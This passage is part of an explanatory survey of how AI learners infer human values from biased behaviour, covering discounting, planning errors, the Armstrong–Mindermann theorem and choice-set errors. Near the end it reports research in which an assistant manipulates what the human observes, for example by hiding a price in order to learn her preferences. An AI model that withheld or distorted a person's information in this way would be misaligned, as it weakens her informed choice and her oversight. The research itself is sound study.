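Hyperbolic discounting may also be an incomplete account of procrastination. *A Computational Model of Self-Signaling in Procrastination* argues that discounting models cannot easily explain which tasks people put off, why putting them off often feels bad, and when people start. It proposes that people avoid work partly because they fear finding out they are bad at it. If that is Alice's reason, a learner that models only discounting will mistake her fear for impatience and could misjudge how much she cares.

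### Temptation on the way to lunch

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) tested whether people make similar inferences about one another. In its examples, someone walks through a small grid of streets to find lunch, with choices that include a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. Each restaurant gives one reward on arrival and another a step later, so the model can represent food that is tempting now but less satisfying afterwards.

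In one example, the walker sets out on the shortest route to the cafe but stops at a donut store on the way. Someone who wanted donuts all along would probably have gone to the store's other branch, which was closer to her starting point. A naive discounter might take this route, because she prefers the cafe from a distance but the donuts once she is at the door. In another example, the walker reaches the cafe by a longer route that avoids the donuts. That suggests a *sophisticated* discounter, who foresees the temptation. Mathematically, the two differ only in how they predict their own later choices. The naive walker evaluates those choices using delays measured from the start, whereas the sophisticated walker resets the delay to zero for each choice, because that is the delay she will apply when she gets there.

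Evans and colleagues' learner infers the walker's rewards, beliefs, noise, discount rate and type of discounting together. From the walk that ends at the donut shop, it infers that the walker is either very noisy or a naive discounter. If she is a naive discounter, she must value the cafe more than the donuts, but not by enough to walk past them.

People gave similar explanations. Evans and colleagues showed 120 participants one of these walks, after two others that suggested a preference for the cafe. The participants gave their highest ratings to explanations in which the walker gave in to temptation or avoided it. In a second experiment, 71 participants saw no earlier walks and wrote their own explanations. Both they and the model favoured simpler explanations, such as a preference for one donut store over the other or a false belief about which shops were open. Temptation explains the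 route only if the rewards fall in a narrow range, as they do for Alice, so the learner needs more evidence to favour it.

A third experiment showed 50 participants the same walker choosing donuts twice and taking the long route to the cafe once. A learner without discounting infers that she prefers donuts. The learner with discounting gave a 59% probability that she prefers the cafe, and 54% of the participants thought she did. Both figures are close to 50%, and the participants' figure had a margin of error of 7 points. The experiment is better evidence against the simpler rule that people value most whatever they choose most often.

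The walkers were fictional, so Evans and colleagues could only compare their learner's inferences with those of human judges, who may share a mistaken theory of temptation. The researchers list finding a better standard as a priority for later work.

### Mistaken plans and goals

Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, built a model in which people can make mistakes in their plans, actions and goals. Their simulated agent plans a limited and varying number of steps ahead, carries out that partial plan and then plans again, so it can reach a dead end. It occasionally performs an action it didn't intend. It can also confuse its goal with a similar one, for example by stacking lettered blocks to spell "paer" when it wants "pear".

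In one puzzle, an agent wants a red gem behind two locked doors, and each key works only once. The agent uses a key on the first door without collecting the others and gets stuck at the second. Human observers recognised that it wanted the red gem as soon as it opened the first door, even though it could no longer reach the gem. The learner that allowed for bad planning did the same. A Boltzmann learner assigned less probability to the red gem and more to a yellow one, the only gem the agent could still reach without a key. The Boltzmann model assumes that people work out all the consequences in advance and make mistakes only in individual actions, so it treats locking oneself out as evidence of not wanting the red gem.

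The full model's inferences had a correlation of 0.87 with the average human judgement across 16 versions of the gem puzzle, and 0.86 on the word puzzles. But the Boltzmann model did surprisingly well on the word puzzles when a planning mistake added only one or two moves. Alanqary and colleagues suspect that these mistakes are short enough to look like random slips. Simple noise may therefore be an adequate model of errors that people quickly correct, but a much less adequate one of errors they can't undo.

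A learner can also estimate how far ahead real people plan. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob and colleagues, 2024) did this in three tasks, including predicting the next move in human chess games. Its models matched or outperformed Boltzmann models, and the estimated planning budgets correlated with measures of the players' skill. Some people make mistakes because they are still learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how to infer the reward of someone whose choices improve over time. It proves that some methods have guarantees and that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

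### When mistakes reveal more than perfect choices

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that a biased person can reveal more about her reward than a rational one, provided the learner models her bias correctly.

They began with the Bellman update, a formula that a rational planner applies repeatedly to calculate the value of every state:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

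The sum runs over the possible next states s′. Changing one part of the formula at a time produces a range of biases:

| Part of the formula | Change | Resulting bias |
|---|---|---|
| max | Favour better actions without always taking the best | Boltzmann noise |
| P | Misjudge how likely outcomes are | Illusion of control, optimism or pessimism |
| r | Shrink large gains and losses, and give losses a different weight | Loss aversion |
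| The sum of present and future reward | Count mainly the larger of the two | Caring about the best moment and ignoring duration |
| γ | Discount the future more steeply, or ignore it after a few steps | Short-sightedness |

Chan and colleagues simulated people with each bias in 20 randomly generated decision problems, each with 64 candidate reward functions. They gave the learner the correct human model, including the strength of the bias. With 30 steps of behaviour, every bias except the one based on loss aversion had at least one strength at which the learner did better than with a perfectly rational person. Many other strengths made inference worse, especially the extreme ones.

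In the kitchen example, a rational H who prefers coffee makes it every morning, whether she likes it one unit more than tea or two. With β = 2, a Boltzmann-rational H makes it 88% of the time in the first case and 98% in the second, so a learner can infer how much she cares from a long record of her mornings. Chan and colleagues prove that in some problems rational behaviour reveals nothing about θ, while Boltzmann-rational behaviour, observed in full, identifies it exactly. But this works only if the learner already knows β.

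They found a similar effect in a driving simulation with four candidate reward functions. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars under all four. One who planned only three or five steps ahead went off the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed, and otherwise merged too. After watching the seven-step driver, the learner typically gave the true reward function a probability of about 25%, no better than guessing. After watching the three-step driver, it gave the true function about 50%.

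As in the office game, a learner with the wrong human model can do worse than if it had not watched at all. When Chan and colleagues had a learner treat biased people as Boltzmann-rational, its conclusions were in some cases less accurate than its prior. A model with the right type of bias but the wrong strength often did better than the Boltzmann assumption, and even a model that mistook one form of short-sightedness for another helped. To learn more from a biased person than from a rational one, however, the learner needed a precise model of the bias, which it had only because the researchers had created the biases themselves.

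### What the machine should do differently

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues that a model of mistakes improves the learner's estimates and also gives it a basis for doing better than the person it learns from. Without such a model, even a machine that predicts a person perfectly can only imitate her. If it predicts that Alice will write her paper on the ninth day and acts exactly as she would, it will also write the paper on the ninth day.

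Many applications of AI will require better decisions than human experts can make. A machine that makes them has to depart from human behaviour somewhere, so it needs a way to decide which parts of that behaviour were mistakes. The error model, which Christiano calls "the main affair", determines which behaviour the machine treats as a mistake and which it preserves.

An assistant that considers Alice's discounting a mistake would urge her to start on the first day, while one that considers it part of what she wants would leave her alone until the ninth. Both assistants can use the same formula with the same k and make identical predictions about her. Christiano points out that the usual rule in machine learning, that more accurate models are better, doesn't show how to separate the good part of human decisions from the bad. The next section covers an impossibility theorem that makes a related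 point precise.

He also doubts that anyone can simply write down the error model. He argues that people are not rational agents with some noise added. Evolution shaped their decisions to spread their genes, and describing how they fall short of rationally pursuing fixed goals may be no easier than describing all of their behaviour. *What are biases anyway*, an essay on toy models of biased agents, adds that "bias" covers very different kinds of mathematical object. For example, discounting changes the weight of a reward, optimism changes a probability, and poor planning cuts a search short.

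Christiano isolates the difficulty in what he calls the "easy goal inference problem". The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a complete table of what that person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The problem is easy in that it removes every practical obstacle, including the shortage of data. Christiano still considers it wide open, even for a simulated person who makes fairly simple decisions in a toy universe.

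He concedes that simple error models are good enough in narrow domains where people are roughly rational, such as driving from one place to another. He doubts that they can work for designing a city, running a company or setting good policies. Most of the successes described above come from even narrower domains, where the researchers chose a handful of possible goals and biases in advance.

Steinhardt and Evans give the example of Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a treatment that always worked were available. He may be in denial about the risks, or may expect to relapse whatever he does. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour accurately in a wide range of situations, but that doesn't mean an assistant should offer him cigarettes. People judge such cases from their experience of addiction, and Steinhardt and Evans think this experience would be hard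 to turn into formal assumptions. They discuss a proposal to rely on the choices people make after careful thought, expert advice or a trial period, but turning this into a safe and practical algorithm remains difficult.

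## Why behaviour cannot tell the learner which model of mistakes is right

The learners in the previous section could recover values from irrational behaviour because their designers had told them which mistakes to look for. A learner can't work out both H's biases and her reward function from her behaviour alone, however long it watches her. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They show that any behaviour fits any reward function, given a suitable account of the person's mistakes. They also argue, less conclusively, that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem.

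### Splitting behaviour in two

Armstrong and Mindermann describe H by a pair (p, R). The reward function R gives each action in each state a number between −1 and 1. The planner p maps a reward function to a policy, and it contains all of H's rationality and biases. A perfectly rational planner returns the best policy for any reward function, while a procrastinator's planner returns policies that involve a lot of waiting. A pair is *compatible* with H's behaviour when p(R) = π, where π is her actual policy.

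To rule out a shortage of data, they assume that the learner already knows H's policy π and the environment perfectly. It can predict what H will do in every state, so watching her more would teach it nothing. Its remaining task is to split π into a planner and a reward function.

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π no matter which reward function it receives. They call the proof trivial, but the theorem means that a complete record of H's behaviour rules out no reward function. It also rules out few planners, since a planner only has to produce π for some reward function.

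For a Bayesian learner, the trouble appears in the human model. The probability of H's behaviour given her reward function is an average over planners:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

The sum runs over all planners, and P(p) is the probability the learner gives to each one before watching H. Without P(p), the left-hand side is undefined and the learner can't apply Bayes' rule. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

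Watching H in many environments doesn't remove the ambiguity here, although Amin and Singh could use this method to remove most of the ambiguity about an optimal agent. A new environment adds states, and what H does in them becomes part of π. The theorem then applies to the extended policy as it did to the original.

### Three bad explanations of a routine

Suppose H makes coffee every morning and tea every evening. There are two states, morning and evening, and two actions. Most people would guess that she likes coffee in the morning and tea in the evening. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three other kinds of explanation, which they call degenerate:

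- An *indifferent planner* with zero reward. H cares about nothing and follows her routine regardless.
- A *greedy planner*, which picks the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever H does and 0 for anything else.
- An *anti-greedy planner*, which picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever H does and 0 for anything else.

The table lists the rewards in each case and the resulting choices.

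| Planner | Coffee, morning | Tea, morning | Coffee, evening | Tea, evening | Choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Coffee, then tea, by fixed routine |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Coffee, then tea (the higher number each time) |
| Anti-greedy | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Coffee, then tea (the lower number each time) |

All three predict H's behaviour perfectly, but a robot that maximises her reward would act very differently under each. With zero reward, it would have no reason to do anything for her. With the greedy pair, it would preserve her routine exactly, because every lapse counts as something she wanted. With the anti-greedy pair, it would bring her tea in the morning and coffee in the evening.

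The anti-greedy pair is one case of a general construction. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that does with R what p would do with −R. The two minus signs cancel, so (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. Every explanation of H's behaviour therefore has an opposite that fits equally well, in which she wants the reverse and reliably fails to get it. For example, if H usually picks the worse option, like the anti-rational human with a negative β, then her choosing coffee suggests that she prefers tea.

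More choices don't help a learner that is unsure which kind of person H is. Suppose it gives 90% to a Boltzmann-rational H with β = 2 and 10% to an anti-rational H with β = −2, and initially has no opinion about which drink she prefers. After she makes one coffee, the probability that she prefers coffee is

0.9 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.12 ≈ 80%

After a hundred coffees in a row, the learner's probability that the person prefers coffee is about 90%, and it can never go higher. That limit is the probability the designers originally gave to β = 2. The observed choices haven't changed it, because a coffee-lover with β = 2 and a tea-lover with β = −2 are equally likely to produce any given sequence of drinks.

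### What a wrong guess can cost

If the learner can't rule out any reward function, it might at least look for a policy that does tolerably well under all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show how little this achieves. The regret of a robot's policy π under a reward function R is the value of the best policy for R minus the value of π. For any policy π,

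max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

So whatever the robot does, there is a reward function under which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible robot could lose.

The half comes from the sign flip. Let M be the largest possible regret, and let R₀ be a reward function under which some policy has that regret. M is then the gap between the best and worst policies under R₀. Let x be the robot's regret under R₀. If H's reward function is −R₀ instead, the best and worst policies change places, and the robot's regret is M − x. The two regrets add up to M, so at least one of them must be M/2 or more.

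For example, suppose a robot serves H either coffee or tea, and each could be worth anything from −1 to 1 to her. If the robot always serves coffee, the loss could be 2, the largest possible, because she may value coffee at −1 and tea at 1. If it tosses a coin, its expected loss is at most 1, and no other strategy has a lower worst-case expected loss.

The bound describes the worst case but not its likelihood. A learner with well-chosen prior probabilities might do much better on average, but those probabilities can't come from H's behaviour.

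### Why simplicity may not help

Results like these are known as No Free Lunch theorems, which say that no method of learning works without assumptions. They usually matter little in practice, because a general preference for simple explanations (Occam's razor) is a sufficient assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann make the surprising argument that this preference is not enough to identify the right model of human mistakes.

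They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given object. In the standard prior built on this measure, each extra bit of program roughly halves an explanation's probability. Suppose the simplest pair compatible with H's behaviour needs a program a million bits long. Adding the instruction "apply p to R" turns that program into one for the policy π. Adding "return this policy whatever the reward" then gives a program for the indifferent planner, and including the zero reward function adds almost no length. If these additions total 100 bits, the degenerate pair needs at most 1,000,100 bits, so it is always close to the minimum.

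The other two degenerate pairs also take little code. A greedy planner is a loop that finds the largest number in a list, and its reward function runs π and checks whether an action matches. Turning any pair (p, R) into its opposite (−p, −R) takes two minus signs.

The *reasonable* pair is the one that matches human judgements about what H wants and where she goes wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann expect it to be considerably more complex. If describing it took 1,010,000 bits, the learner would favour the indifferent planner by a factor of at least 2⁹⁹⁰⁰. No observation could reverse this, because both pairs make the same predictions.

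Their main reason is that the reasonable pair contains a great deal of information about biases. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, an effect called anchoring. To describe H, the planner has to specify how strong anchoring is for her and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs need no such detail, because H never makes a mistake according to the greedy pair's reward function and makes the same mistake every time according to the anti-greedy pair's.

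They also argue that much of this information can't come from H's behaviour, because the information depends on who is judging her. One study found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, participants disagreed about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a puzzle about risky choices, and some changed their minds when the researchers argued for one of the answers. Philosophers and economists have also long looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour, without finding one that everybody accepts.

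These claims do not all have the same standing:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Every reward function fits every policy under some planner | Proved |
| A robot's worst-case regret is at least half the maximum | Proved by Everitt and colleagues |
| The three degenerate pairs are compatible with H's policy | Proved |
| The degenerate pairs are close to the simplest, and (−p, −R) is about as simple as (p, R) | Proved for programming languages in which the conversions are short |
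| The reasonable pair is not close to the simplest | Conjecture, with informal arguments |

The condition about programming languages matters because Kolmogorov complexity depends on the language. Someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the reasonable pair and every other pair takes a very long program. Switching between two languages changes all complexities by at most a constant, but there is no limit on how large that constant can be. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore define a language as reasonable if the conversions add no more than c bits, where c seems "intuitively low enough". They call their statements about reasonable languages semi-formal and acknowledge that defining a reasonable language is a long-standing open problem.

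### Could the reasonable explanation be the simplest?

The conjecture is the weakest part of the argument. A reasonable account of H may be very complicated and still be the simplest one available, because her behaviour is complicated too. If the shortest way to generate π is to run her reasonable reward function through her reasonable planner, then any program for a degenerate pair must contain both, plus some extra code, so the reasonable pair is simpler. In the example above it could be simpler by 100 bits, which means odds of 2¹⁰⁰ to one in its favour under the simplicity prior. Armstrong and Mindermann's proofs do not rule this out.

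Their informal arguments may also be too broad, because similar arguments would apply to physics. Physicists explain events by laws that act on initial conditions. A degenerate alternative has empty initial conditions and a single law that lists everything that ever happens. The actual laws of physics are complicated and physicists haven't finished finding them, yet few people conclude that simplicity is no guide to finding them.

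The comparison is imperfect because experimenters can set up many initial conditions and watch the same laws act on each, while the learner sees H's planner act on only one reward function.

The argument from biases also gives some support to the conjecture. Anyone with the reasonable pair can calculate how far H falls short of her own goals in every state, so a program that generates the pair needs only a small addition to generate a complete table of her errors. Unless a short program can produce that table from π, the reasonable pair must be more complex than π, and therefore more complex than the degenerate pairs. Nobody has found such a program, which is evidence for the conjecture but doesn't prove it. Nobody can settle the question by measuring the complexities either, because no general procedure computes Kolmogorov complexity.

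Even if the conjecture is false, the sign flip remains a problem. The reasonable pair might be a few bits simpler than its opposite, but that difference would come from a language's notation for minus signs, not from anything about H.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. A penalty on running time counts against the greedy pair, which has to run π once for every available action, but it doesn't remove the indifferent planner, which is as fast as π itself. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function fails because each degenerate pair has one trivial half. Requiring the two halves to be about equally complex excludes all three pairs, but not mixtures of them, such as an H who is indifferent in the morning and greedy in the evening.

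In a note introducing *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Armstrong's essay version of the result, the AI researcher Rohin Shah is more cautious about how far it extends. He points out that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and doesn't clearly cover every technique machine learning uses to favour simple models, though he considers it suggestive.

### Ruling out absurd explanations by hand

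A reader of the essay objected that ordinary events already discredit the degenerate explanations. That morning he had picked up a knife and made a sandwich, when he could have stabbed himself. He thought it absurd to explain this by saying that he wanted to stab himself and failed, and hardly better to say that he didn't care. He argued that a few tests like this should eliminate most of the dangerous reward functions.

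Armstrong agreed that any particular reward function is easy to reject. It takes very little information to say that people have preferences and are neither always rational nor always anti-rational. But he expected many other wrong explanations to remain that are simpler than the right one. Someone who kept adding tests until only the right explanation was left would in effect have written the reward function by hand. The reader replied that it might be enough to make the harmful explanations rare. They didn't resolve this, and the theorem can't settle it because it doesn't cover learners with extra assumptions.

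A comment on *Reward learning summary* proposes a more systematic test, an "evolutionary prior". It scores each planner by the average reward it would earn on randomly chosen reward functions, and treats high-scoring planners as more likely to exist. This makes anti-greedy planners improbable. However, the perfect planner scores highest, and it also reproduces H's routine if her reward is 1 for whatever she does. A learner that relied too much on this prior would treat all of her mistakes as preferences.

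### Normative assumptions

Both proposals add something that the learner couldn't get from watching H. Armstrong and Mindermann call such an addition a *normative assumption*. The essay *Normative assumptions*, which builds on their model, defines it as one that distinguishes between two pairs that lead to the same policy. The learner can treat it as a change to its prior probabilities or as an extra update after it sees H act.

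The most familiar assumption is that H is fully rational, which leaves only one possible planner. In the kitchen example, the learner then concludes that H wants coffee in the morning and tea in the evening, and it rules out the opposite explanation. However, it can no longer recognise any behaviour as a mistake.

Another possible assumption is that expressions of regret are accurate, where "regret" has its everyday meaning of wishing that things had gone differently. In the essay's example, someone is randomly given either a sword or an iPhone. She says she is happy if she gets the sword and unhappy if she gets the iPhone. Her behaviour is compatible with either preference, because she didn't choose the gift and her words are just another action. If the learner assumes that stated regret is accurate, it can conclude that she prefers the sword.

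She could still be completely anti-rational: she might want the sword, want to lie about it, and botch the lie. The essay excludes this by adding a case where she can influence which gift she receives. If she tries to get the sword and then says she is happy with it, she is pursuing what she says she wants. She could still be bad only at lying, but that explanation is more complicated because it requires a planner that works well for gifts and backwards for speech. Occam's razor becomes useful here, once a normative assumption has been made.

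The assumption is also false in many situations. A person who has just unwrapped a present from a beloved but formal relative will probably say she likes it, whether or not she does. Designers could specify when to believe her, but every exception makes the assumption more complicated, and the simplicity of an explanation is then a weaker reason to prefer it. The essay suggests asking people when their expressions of regret are genuine, but the learner would then need to assume that those answers are accurate.

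According to the essay, normative assumptions are part of the definition of H's reward function. They are neither correct nor incorrect in themselves, and the test is whether people find the resulting definition good. One commenter objected that this assumes there are no moral facts independent of human attitudes. If there is a fact about what H really wants, an assumption could be wrong about it even though no observation would expose the error. Either way, the designers have to choose an assumption that they can't check against H's behaviour.

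### Looking inside H's head

The theorem concerns H's policy, so it might seem not to apply to evidence about how her brain produces that policy. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which such evidence would help. A poker player holds a very strong hand, which only one unlikely combination could beat, but her opponent is betting with great confidence. She calls his bet. She may want his money and believe, from the cards, that she will win. Or she may be attracted to him, want to flatter him by letting him win, and believe from his confidence that he will. The two goals are exact opposites in this situation, but both lead her to call.

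If the player were a computer program, someone could read the code. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above 50%. The other would estimate it from her opponent's behaviour and call if it was below 50%. But reading the code reveals her goal only if labels such as "chance of winning" mean what they appear to mean. Neurons have no labels, so a scientist who says that some pattern of activity represents wanting is assuming something about what wanting is.

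Armstrong's essay describes a simpler agent whose goal is unclear even though its complete algorithm is known. The agent keeps pressing one button until an outsider presses a switch, then presses a second button until the outsider presses the switch again. It may want to press the first button, in which case the switch overrides its will, like coercive brain surgery. It may want to press the second, in which case the switch frees it from an annoying obligation. Or the switch may change which button it enjoys pressing. Inspecting the algorithm more closely won't settle the question, because the algorithm is already fully known.

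*Normative assumptions need not be complex* offers a more hopeful argument, based on a short program that searches an agent's code for one part that turns histories into numbers and another that uses those numbers to choose actions. If the program finds both and can confirm that the agent acts this way, it returns the first part as the reward function. Such a program could identify a reward function far more complicated than itself, so designers may not have to write out H's values, even if the reasonable pair is extremely complex. But on a human brain, this program would find nothing and return zero. A version for people would need further assumptions about how human minds work, and nobody has written one yet.

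Neuroscience could also turn up too many candidates for what a machine should maximise. Butlin, in *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, points out that humans value things in many different ways, and that an AI could learn what we value in any one of these ways or in some combination of them. If researchers found a reward signal in H's brain, they would still have to decide whether a machine should maximise it.

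### Agreement about who is irrational

People seem to solve this problem constantly in everyday life. Almost everyone agrees, for example, that anchoring is a bias rather than a human value. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but reply that their theorem applies to human observers as well. If people reach similar conclusions about one another, they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they didn't learn from observation.

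The first part of that inference is secure, since observers who agree on a unique explanation must be using something besides behaviour. The second part, that they are using more than a preference for simplicity, depends on the disputed conjecture. If the reasonable pair is the simplest, people might agree only because they all prefer simple explanations. The disagreements between cultures count against this, as do the people who changed their minds about the Allais paradox. Agreement also doesn't show that the shared assumptions are right. People may find one another easy to interpret because they have similar minds, and a machine without such a mind would have to get the assumptions from somewhere else.

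A learner's designers often supply assumptions about human mistakes without noticing. For example, programmers might train a system to recognise clickbait, meaning posts that people click on but wouldn't, on reflection, want to see. Click records alone can't show which clicks people would endorse. The programmers label examples using their own sense of what other people really want, and the system learns from those labels.

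A system that only had to predict clicks wouldn't need to distinguish preferences from mistakes. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* argues more generally that we can attribute preferences to people in order to satisfy them, which is a different aim from predicting what they will do. Christiano's doubts about error models also came from this difference.

The learner can infer more when it makes a stronger assumption about how the human chooses. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied a human who is still learning what to do. If the learner assumes only that her choices improve enough for her average regret to approach zero over time, it can in general identify only her preferred action in each state. When they assumed Boltzmann rationality instead, they could bound the error in the estimated rewards, with a bound that depended on how often she visited each state. But they note that a perfectly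 Boltzmann-rational person would have to know the value of every action exactly, which real people don't.

Even a correct assumption about the planner may not be enough. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) examines people who discount the future hyperbolically, as Alice did when she put off her paper, or in any other way that doesn't use a constant γ. It proves that their behaviour doesn't reveal enough about their rewards to determine which policy would be best for them. The learner in these proofs already knows how such people discount, so its designers would also need to make an assumption about the rewards before it could reliably choose on people's behalf.

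## The model of the human's world: options, beliefs and concepts

A learner with a perfect account of how H reasons can still get her values wrong. To predict how she would act under a given reward function, it also needs a *world model*, which describes what she could have done, what she knew and what she expected her actions to bring about. Designers tend to base this model on the world as they know it. Most of the people in this section choose sensibly given the world as they see it, but the learner misreads them because it assumes they see it differently.

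### Options she never had

A supermarket stocks two packets of peanuts. One is expensive and has flashy packaging, while the other is cheaper and plainer and contains more peanuts. A shopper notices only the flashy packet and buys it. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, point out that a robot that assumes she compared both packets will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

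The mistake comes from the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, which sums over every option H could have picked. Suppose β = 2 and the learner thinks H is equally likely to value the expensive packet one unit more or one unit less than the cheap one. If the sum includes both packets, one purchase of the expensive packet raises the probability that she prefers it from 50% to 88%, and five purchases raise the odds to about 22,000 to one. If the sum includes only the packet she noticed, the formula gives her purchase a probability of 1 whatever she prefers, so the learner correctly learns nothing about her preference.

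Freedman and colleagues call the options open to a person her *choice set*. They classify errors in the learner's list of these options by whether it omits some of them, adds options she lacked, or does both, and by whether the best option across her choice set and the learner's list was open to her. They set aside cases where she does something that isn't on the learner's list, because the learner would detect this and could fall back on cautious behaviour.

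They then simulated each class of error 24 times in small grid worlds with a goal and patches of lava. Regret here is how much worse the robot did than one with the correct list, so negative regret means that the wrong list happened to help.

| Class | The learner's list | Did the human have the best option? | Mean regret | Effect on the learner's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Omits some of her options | Yes | 0.04 | Usually too high |
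| A2 | Adds options she lacked | Yes | −0.04 | Usually too low |
| A3 | Omits some and adds others | Yes | −0.001 | Usually too high |
| B2 | Adds options she lacked | No | 0.23 | Usually too low |
| B3 | Omits some and adds others | No | 2.06 | No clear tendency |

The median regret was zero in every class, so a wrong list often made no difference to what the robot did. The high average for B3 comes from a few cases with very high regret, the worst being 24.7.

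A small example shows how these disasters happen. Suppose three routes cross one, two and three squares of lava. H dislikes lava, but the one-square route is closed to her, so she takes the two-square route. The learner is undecided whether each square of lava is worth +1 or −1 to her, and again β = 2. Its probability that she dislikes lava then depends on its list:

- With the correct list (two or three squares), it is 88%.
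- If the learner adds the one-square route, it is 50%, because her choice is now in the middle of the list.
- If the learner adds the one-square route and also omits the three-square route, it is 12%, because she seems to have picked the route with the most lava.

Freedman and colleagues also prove that wrong lists do no harm on average under certain conditions. If H would choose the same thing from either of two lists, swapping her list with the learner's reverses the sign of the regret, so the two cases cancel out. This is why A1 and A2 mirror each other in the table. The result applies only if both mistakes are equally common, which there is little reason to expect. For example, a shopper probably overlooks products on the shelf more often than the shop's robot does.

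They advise making the learner's list too long rather than too short, since a long list is less likely to omit the options that H rejected. This would prevent the reversal in the lava example but not the one in the supermarket, where the robot's list was already too long. The robot got her preferences backwards there because the only packet she noticed was the worst on its list. In another of their simulations, the human considered only routes that end at the goal, as people might because "goal" can mean an end. The robot's list also included a route that avoided the lava and ended elsewhere. This extra route led to a regret of 0.67.

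The learner must also decide which of H's movements were choices. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a video in which someone attacks a pilot, who hits back by reflex. If software labels the blow as an action, the learner treats it as one the pilot chose from several options, and so as evidence about the pilot's values. Philosophers and neuroscientists might disagree about whether the blow was a choice, but the label is fixed before inference begins.

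### What she didn't know

H may know her options but lack information about them. In one of Steinhardt and Evans' examples, someone walks to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes she knew this will infer that she wanted something else, such as a walk. In another example, someone takes a drug that is widely known not to work. She may believe that it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want the side effects.

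Forgetting is harder to represent than ignorance. People forget some strings of characters and remember others, and standard models of limited information don't capture this well. A learner that watches someone repeatedly reset her password might infer that resetting it is her goal, when she actually keeps forgetting it.

The original CIRL game can't describe the walk to the café, because both players always see the full state of the world. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies a version in which each player receives separate observations. The rules specify how likely each observation is, given the state and what both players did. For example, they could specify that H sees the "closed" sign only when she reaches the door. An assistant that knows these rules can work out that she set off without knowing the café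 was closed. Designers then have to specify what H can see from where, and a mistake in doing so brings back the original problem.

The assistant's own actions can also affect what H sees. Emmons and colleagues say that an action *interferes* with her observations if another action would have had the same effects on the world and the reward but given her a more informative view. One view is less informative than another if she could have produced it herself by randomly blurring the other. Emmons and colleagues find several reasons for an assistant to interfere even when it shares her goals.

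One reason is that the assistant knows something and has no other way to communicate it. Suppose it knows the milk is sour and can't speak, but can switch off the fridge light. If both players understand that a dark fridge means sour milk, switching off the light warns H, though it also hides how much milk is left. Emmons and colleagues prove that sometimes every optimal assistant takes actions like this. They also prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies without interference if the assistant's policy is judged as a whole, because the darkness then counts as information too.

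The assistant may also interfere to find out what H wants. Suppose one packet of coffee is both tastier and cheaper than another. An H who considers only her immediate reward will buy it whether she cares about taste or price, so the assistant learns nothing. If the assistant hides the first packet's price, and the other packet is visibly cheaper than most, an H who cares only about price will buy the other one. She pays a little more this time, and the assistant serves her better afterwards. The assistant has no such incentive if H plays optimally or can tell it what she prefers.

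The last reason comes from the Boltzmann model. Suppose H prefers coffee to tea by three units when the beans are fresh and by one unit when they are stale, and each is equally likely. With β = 2, if H reads a freshness label, she makes coffee 99.8% of the time with fresh beans and 88% of the time with stale ones, or 94% on average. Without the label, she expects coffee to be worth two units more than tea, so she makes it 98% of the time. Coffee is the better drink in both cases, so removing the label reduces her mistakes and raises her expected reward from 1.94 to 1.96.

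This argument depends on treating the randomness in her choices as error. If the randomness instead reflects passing reasons of her own, as economists assume, she can only benefit from the label. The assistant can't tell from her choices alone which of these is true.

Emmons and colleagues avoid calling this interference deception. If H knows the assistant's policy, interference leaves her less certain about the world, but her beliefs remain accurate in the sense that things she considers 70% likely happen 70% of the time. If she instead takes what she sees at face value, her beliefs can become inaccurate. In the paper's simulations, the assistant's incentive to interfere grew with the amount of private information it had, and the interference also destroyed information that H could have used.

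### What she expected to happen

People can see a situation clearly and still be wrong about what their actions will do. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) cites a classic study in which people's judgements about projectiles were closer to Aristotle's physics than to Newton's, because people tend to underestimate inertia. For example, a driver who skids on an icy road probably expected the car to stop.

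Reddy and colleagues assume that H plans well given her beliefs about how the world works. They replace the real transition probabilities in the Bellman update with the ones she believes in, T̂, and assume she then chooses actions by the Boltzmann rule. The learner has to infer T̂ from her choices rather than from what happened after each action, because H may have expected something else.

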